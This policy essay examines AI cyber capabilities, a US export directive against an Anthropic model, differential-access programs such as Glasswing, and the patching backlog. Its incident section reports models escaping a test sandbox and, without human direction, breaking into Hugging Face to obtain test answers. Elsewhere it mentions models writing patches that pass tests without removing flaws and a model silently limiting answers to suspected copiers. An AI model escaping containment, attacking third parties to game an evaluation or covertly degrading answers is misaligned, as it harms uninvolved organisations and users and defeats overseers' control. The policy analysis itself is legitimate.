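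Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, to work on standards for later models and to tell the government about malicious use. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

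### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for certain exports. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce cited a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person.

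It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks this law best fits a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, but ordinary users never receive them. A model's answers might qualify if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. Merely using a model over the internet is the hardest case for the government, because BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

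Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers to copy some of the original's abilities. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, tests this argument against the treatment of ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

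### Objections to the directive, and the case for it

Matthew Ferren, a CFR fellow who formerly worked on military cyber strategy at the Defense Department, objected to the directive mainly on security grounds. In CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, published on June 22, he cited estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. He wants American organizations to fix as many flaws as possible before China catches up, which requires giving capable models to many defenders, even if some attackers get them too. He argued that the directive wasted part of this opportunity.

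The loss of time was fairly small. US partners approved on June 26 had gone two weeks without Mythos 5, after using it for only three days. Anthropic's older models remained available, presumably including Mythos Preview for organizations that already had it. Fable 5 was offline for longer, but its safeguards already blocked much cybersecurity work.

Later events have given more support to Ferren's concern about allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its international Glasswing partners. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the decision undermined the government's program to promote exports of American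 AI.

Ferren also wants Commerce to close the loopholes through which Chinese companies obtain American-designed chips. The two positions are consistent because chip controls raise costs for Chinese companies without taking tools away from American or allied defenders. Preventing distillation, which he also supports, is harder without affecting allies. On June 11, Anthropic apologized for having Fable 5 silently limit its answers to users suspected of copying it. Ferren cites such hidden limits as a reason for allies to distrust American models.

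Several groups criticized the government's evidence and process. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes a June 14 open letter that asked the government to reconsider. AI Village, a group concerned with AI and security, helped draft the letter, although it accepts that states may regulate AI companies. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) published a critique arguing that export controls need evidence-based risk assessments and that the government should have released some of whatever intelligence it had. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether the government could now switch off an American model whenever anyone reported a flaw.

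No author at CSET, RAND, CNAS, CSIS, CFR or IAPS appears to have defended the directive. A Lawfare article accepts that denying rivals a model with strong offensive abilities could be justified, but rejects the approach. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, by the government relations strategist Hoefer (2026), makes a fuller case for early restrictions without endorsing this one. It contrasts controls only on models that add to what attackers can already do with controls on any model that has a dangerous ability. The narrower approach avoids restricting American companies when doing so brings no benefit. But judging what a model adds takes expertise that agencies may lack, and a government that waits for proof may act too late, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

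This argument is strong for open-weight models, since developers cannot recall published weights. It is weaker for a hosted model such as Fable 5, because the developer can cut off access if serious misuse appears. Even after a cutoff, attackers would keep any vulnerabilities they had found and any answers they had collected for distillation. A short suspension while experts examine a serious jailbreak could therefore be reasonable. The June directive came without a published standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find.

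### How long a restriction can last

Restrictions on American models lose their effect as foreign and open-weight models catch up. Withers judged in September 2025 that these models were only months behind the American frontier, and Ferren puts the gap at three to eight months. Kimi K2.7 repeated the Fable 5 findings, which shows that no gap remained for some tasks, although Mythos 5 could perform harder ones.

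Ferren, writing for CFR, expects America's adversaries to get advanced AI capabilities eventually, whether by jailbreaking a public American model, gaining illicit access to a restricted one or building their own. He adds that China's offensive cyber capabilities will keep maturing even if American developers keep their lead. If that lead is three to eight months, a restriction might delay Chinese attackers by about that long but is unlikely to delay them for years.

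Two further problems could shorten the useful life of a restriction. A weaker foreign model may find flaws that a stronger American one misses, a possibility Withers thinks researchers should test. Spies could also steal a frontier model's weights, which take up only a few terabytes. Withers noted that Anthropic had acknowledged it was not yet secure against a concerted effort by an advanced state, and he thought its competitors were probably no better protected. He wants the government to help developers improve their security.

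### Testing and liability

Access restrictions also depend on the government knowing what a model can do. Developers now voluntarily give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, early access to their models. Withers wants Congress to authorize CAISI in law, with stable funding, and to give a government body the power to evaluate frontier models or compel their evaluation.

BIS proposed a more limited rule in September 2024. It would have required developers to report the results of their own safety tests for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> numerical operations, but let them decide how thoroughly to test. The proposal depended on an executive order by President Biden that has since been revoked. Withers would keep a threshold based on training compute as a first filter, because developers can predict whether they will cross it and most would fall below it. But as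 training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss more of the capable models, so he wants regulators to update it.

He also wants evaluators to compare AI models with unaided people, existing tools and foreign models. RAND's trial made one such comparison, between people with and without AI. Under this approach, evaluators in June would have checked whether other models could find the same flaws before recommending restrictions on Fable 5.

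Third Way, a center-left think tank, would require review of the most powerful models and ban the release of any that failed. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if it follows a transparent process set out in law. The company and its critics in government therefore disagreed more about how officials used this power than about whether it should exist.

On liability, Withers wants Congress to define what reasonable care requires of frontier developers. Someone harmed by an AI-enabled attack could sue for negligence now, but would have to prove that the developer failed to act as a reasonably prudent company would, and courts have no closely relevant precedents. Withers favors a high bar for liability, since fear of lawsuits could discourage useful general-purpose models. His framework would cover only large-scale harm to uninvolved people, and only when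 it involves frontier models. Regulators would have to consider what a model adds to the tools already available, and set a higher bar for regulating open-weight models. Federal rules would override some state laws, because a developer can't practically train a separate model for each state.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It ran them with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. Around July 9, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox, moved through OpenAI's systems and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held the answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13, without human direction, they broke into the company's systems to get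 the answers.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an IAPS policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien. The intruders had reached limited internal datasets and some credentials, so the damage was modest.

A review before release would not have covered the unreleased model. In CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan therefore propose extending the executive order's voluntary framework to powerful models that companies use internally. The IAPS paper recommends the same. At CSIS, Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (2026) also found deep flaws in both the security practices of frontier developers and the regulation of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation published differing views. Its article *Control Failure* calls for expert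 regulators who monitor development inside companies. Another of its articles compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread across the internet in 1988, and argues that society should expect and even welcome such accidents because they help it prepare for malicious attacks.

The incident also complicates Withers's case for more government testing. The models escaped during the kind of evaluation he recommends, in which testers try to bring out a model's full hacking ability. More such tests would create more opportunities for escape unless developers and agencies also improve containment.

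Scanlon and Egan support mandatory incident reporting, and point to the AI Incident Reporting Act that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York law, and that even a required report would contain little more than a summary. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also argue for stronger requirements. A company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI took more than a week to find the escape, so Scanlon and Egan would also require information about companies' monitoring and security practices.

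CAISI would need more staff and money to use these reports. Scanlon and Egan put its annual appropriation at about $10 million, compared with about $88 million for the UK's AISI. They cite proposals for CAISI ranging from $59 million to $100 million a year, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends at least $84 million.

Withers's liability framework might not have applied to this case because, although Hugging Face was an uninvolved party, the harm was probably too small to meet his test of large-scale damage. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. They warn that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from the managers who designed and approved the test. Withers had expected such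 disputes, and in 2025 he called for international norms to prevent developers from disclaiming responsibility for what their agents do.

OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards during the attack, while Hugging Face reported that the safeguards and limits on commercial frontier models had hampered its response.

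## Giving defenders the advantage

Hugging Face's complaint shows how limits aimed at attackers can also slow defenders. Defender-first policies try to help defenders directly, through differential access and investment in security. Differential access gives vetted defenders earlier or fuller use of a cyber-capable model than everyone else. Investment in security goes toward improvements such as safer software and faster updates. These improvements last longer than the benefits of early access, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whoever the attacker is, while early access loses its value once attackers have comparable models.

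### How differential access works

Under differential access, a developer decides which defenders to trust, gives them the model, and widens access as its safeguards improve or competitors catch up. Anthropic followed roughly this course with Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, the company said it did not plan to release the model generally, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. For example, it had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

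Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own programs and open-source code for vulnerabilities, and to test their defenses with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

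In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to the project, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many came from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company looked for organizations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

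The public got Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards, a week later. In October, Anthropic opened newer Mythos models to more security professionals. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), those with a paid plan can apply for one of three access tiers. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits vetted companies and independent professionals.

Differential access restricts everyone outside such a program. A security consultant with no place in Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview in April, however legitimate the work, and a private company chose who got in. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* that restricting access concentrates control of AI in a few companies, while government and industry underfund measures that would make society more resilient.

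### IAPS's case for early access, and its reservations

In the IAPS memo *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that attackers will adopt new AI tools faster than most defenders. Attackers have direct financial or strategic motives and fewer obstacles, while many hospitals and utilities lack money, expertise or trust in the tools. Early access gives defenders time to prepare, though perhaps only a few months, since that is how far Chinese models trail American ones.

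Cost is one of the main reservations in the memo. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which adds to Withers's concern that defenders cannot afford to check every system. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want access programs to include cheaper models good enough for widespread use.

They also warn that a restricted model becomes a valuable target, and that its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. Giving more partners access therefore makes the model harder to control. Suppose each partner independently has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an intruder use its access. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 39 percent with 50 partners and about 87 percent with 200.

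Even secure access to a model does not guarantee better security, because someone must connect the model to an organization's systems and act on what it finds. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think the government is best placed to help with this. They want the White House to negotiate access for federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Agencies would use the models to search government-owned software for vulnerabilities, which Glasswing does not cover. For hospitals and utilities that cannot shut down to install every patch, national laboratories and developers would build AI systems that recommend other protections.

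### Investment that helps against any attacker

Some proposals would reduce the number of software flaws. Withers wants software companies to build security in from the start and turn protections on by default. In 2007, the nonprofit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" kinds of vulnerability that were well documented and easy to detect. Most still appear on its list of persistent weaknesses. Companies don't need AI to remove them, so Withers wants the government to use its standards, purchasing and accountability rules to make insecure software less acceptable.

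Withers and Lohn also favor formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it should not. A correct proof rules out the flaw, so even an attacker with a far better AI model cannot exploit it. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that engineers have achieved this only for a few small pieces of software and hardware. AI could speed up the proofs, but Withers points out that people would still have to define precisely what "secure" means for each program. Formal verification therefore looks more useful for selected critical components than for most software now in use.

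Withers also wants federal research agencies to support open-source code, which small teams of volunteers often maintain even when much of the internet depends on it. The Heartbleed bug in a widely used encryption library, for instance, exposed sensitive data. AI could help translate old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors, as a program at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, aims to do.

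Lohn's first recommendation is to reward AI developers for reliability over originality. Much defensive work consists of simple tasks that defenders must repeat thousands of times without error. If an AI system makes 10,000 configuration changes and gets 99 percent right, it still makes 100 mistakes, any of which could create a vulnerability or stop a service. Attackers rely more on novelty, and Lohn thinks research funding, benchmarks and news coverage now favor the novel abilities that help them.

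He also wants funding for live patching, which updates a system without shutting it down. Modeling from 2022, summarized in CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, supports this emphasis on installation. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without that technology, because attackers could use an exploit at once while owners would still take time to install the patch. Making patch adoption five times faster reduced the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25 percent. The model predates today's AI, but the delay in installing patches persists.

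Other measures prepare for attacks that succeed. Lohn wants critical systems to keep manual controls, and operators to keep the skills to use them. He recommends rehearsing the response to a sudden flood of new vulnerabilities, including decisions to switch off critical systems temporarily. Hodgson and colleagues at RAND also recommend more wargames and more resilient infrastructure, along with wider AI expertise in government and responsible use of AI in cyber defense. These steps would be useful whether or not AI favors attackers.

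Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams offer the most detailed plan for funding such work in CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026). They want organizations to strengthen their defenses within months. Congress would require or encourage organizations to find and fix flaws, and would fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. Federal agencies would set security requirements for the software they buy and start applying them six months later, including to contractors. Kuntz and Williams suggest that Glasswing participants help write the requirements. One participant is Google, whose charitable arm funded the report, so agencies would need to make sure the requirements did not favor large suppliers.

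### Whether defenders can use what they get

RAND's Chad Heitzenrater has argued that AI could shift the economics of security in defenders' favor. For that to happen, AI would have to make it cheaper to fix flaws and install the fixes, because if it only made flaws cheaper to find, it would help attackers too.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) doubt that most organizations will keep up. They focus on "trailing-edge organizations," which depend on old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication (a second check besides a password).

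This neglect can be rational while skilled attackers are scarce. If an attack takes $5,000 of expert labor and brings in $2,000 on average, criminals usually won't attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack becomes profitable even though the company's defenses are no weaker. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to invest only after suffering serious damage. By then, matching today's best defenders may not be enough, because attackers will develop exploits faster.

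Some of these organizations can still benefit from other people's work. Kuntz and Williams note that a small business gets much of a large cloud provider's protection by moving its data there. But a utility with custom-built controls may have no supplier ready to make the repairs.

The repairs themselves are also falling behind. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models, including Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software. It gave these figures on November 2, 2026:

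| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Much of the delay comes before maintainers learn of the flaws. The outside firms had confirmed more than three times as many findings as Anthropic had passed on after their review, and the company attributes the backlog to a shortage of people to check and report flaws. Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the 5,087 findings they received. The share of flaws fixed on users' machines was presumably lower, since a patch protects only those who install it.

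Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, judged the results more harshly, based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since September. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, explains that the dashboard's count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

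The wider count better reflects recent progress. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, put it at 421 in early September, so it rose by 208 in about two months. Over the same period, the number of reported findings in the ledger more than doubled, so many reports were still within the 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw. Neither count includes repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own products.

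Low-quality reports add to the burden. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Garrity found in September that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Some unpatched findings may therefore pose little danger, but maintainers have to spend time working out which ones.

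Companies that control their own code have moved faster. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says there that some open-source maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. It has since offered $35 million in Claude credits to organizations that help maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits fund more AI work but don't directly fund human reviewers, who are in short supply.

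AI cannot yet replace those reviewers. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-management company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, often closing only some of the routes or writing code that passed the tests without removing the underlying flaw. The six cases were all difficult, so they don't measure how well AI handles routine repairs, but they suggest that removing human review would be risky.

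### Whether restrictions buy useful time

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of CSET argued in a CyberScoop commentary on July 20 that blocking access to advanced models is not a sustainable answer to the threats those models create. According to CSET's summary, *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), they want federal officials to lead a lasting national plan for cybersecurity, with help from AI companies. Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He thinks freely available models have already closed the gap with frontier models, in which case restricting access would gain little time.

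Supporters of temporary restrictions can value the delay even if they accept that rivals will catch up. Kuntz and Williams say the United States should use a lead of several months to fix vulnerabilities. They support a 30-day government review before developers release new frontier models, and they want officials to fix any flaws it finds instead of saving them for espionage. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

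The pace of repairs limits what defenders can do with such a lead. If open-source maintainers kept releasing about 100 fixes a month, they would need more than three years to work through the 4,458 reported findings that remained unpatched in November. Some of those findings are mistaken or minor, and maintainers could speed up with more help, but they would still finish only a fraction of the work during a delay of several months.

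A short delay in attackers' access to a model helps more when companies can repair widely used products and send the fixes straight to customers, as browser makers do. It helps much less when a utility takes a year to install an update. The case for a restriction therefore depends on defenders having both the model and the staff to make repairs while attackers wait. Differential access can give defenders the model, though the June directive briefly cut off Glasswing partners. Only investment in people and maintenance can ensure that defenders have the staff to use it.
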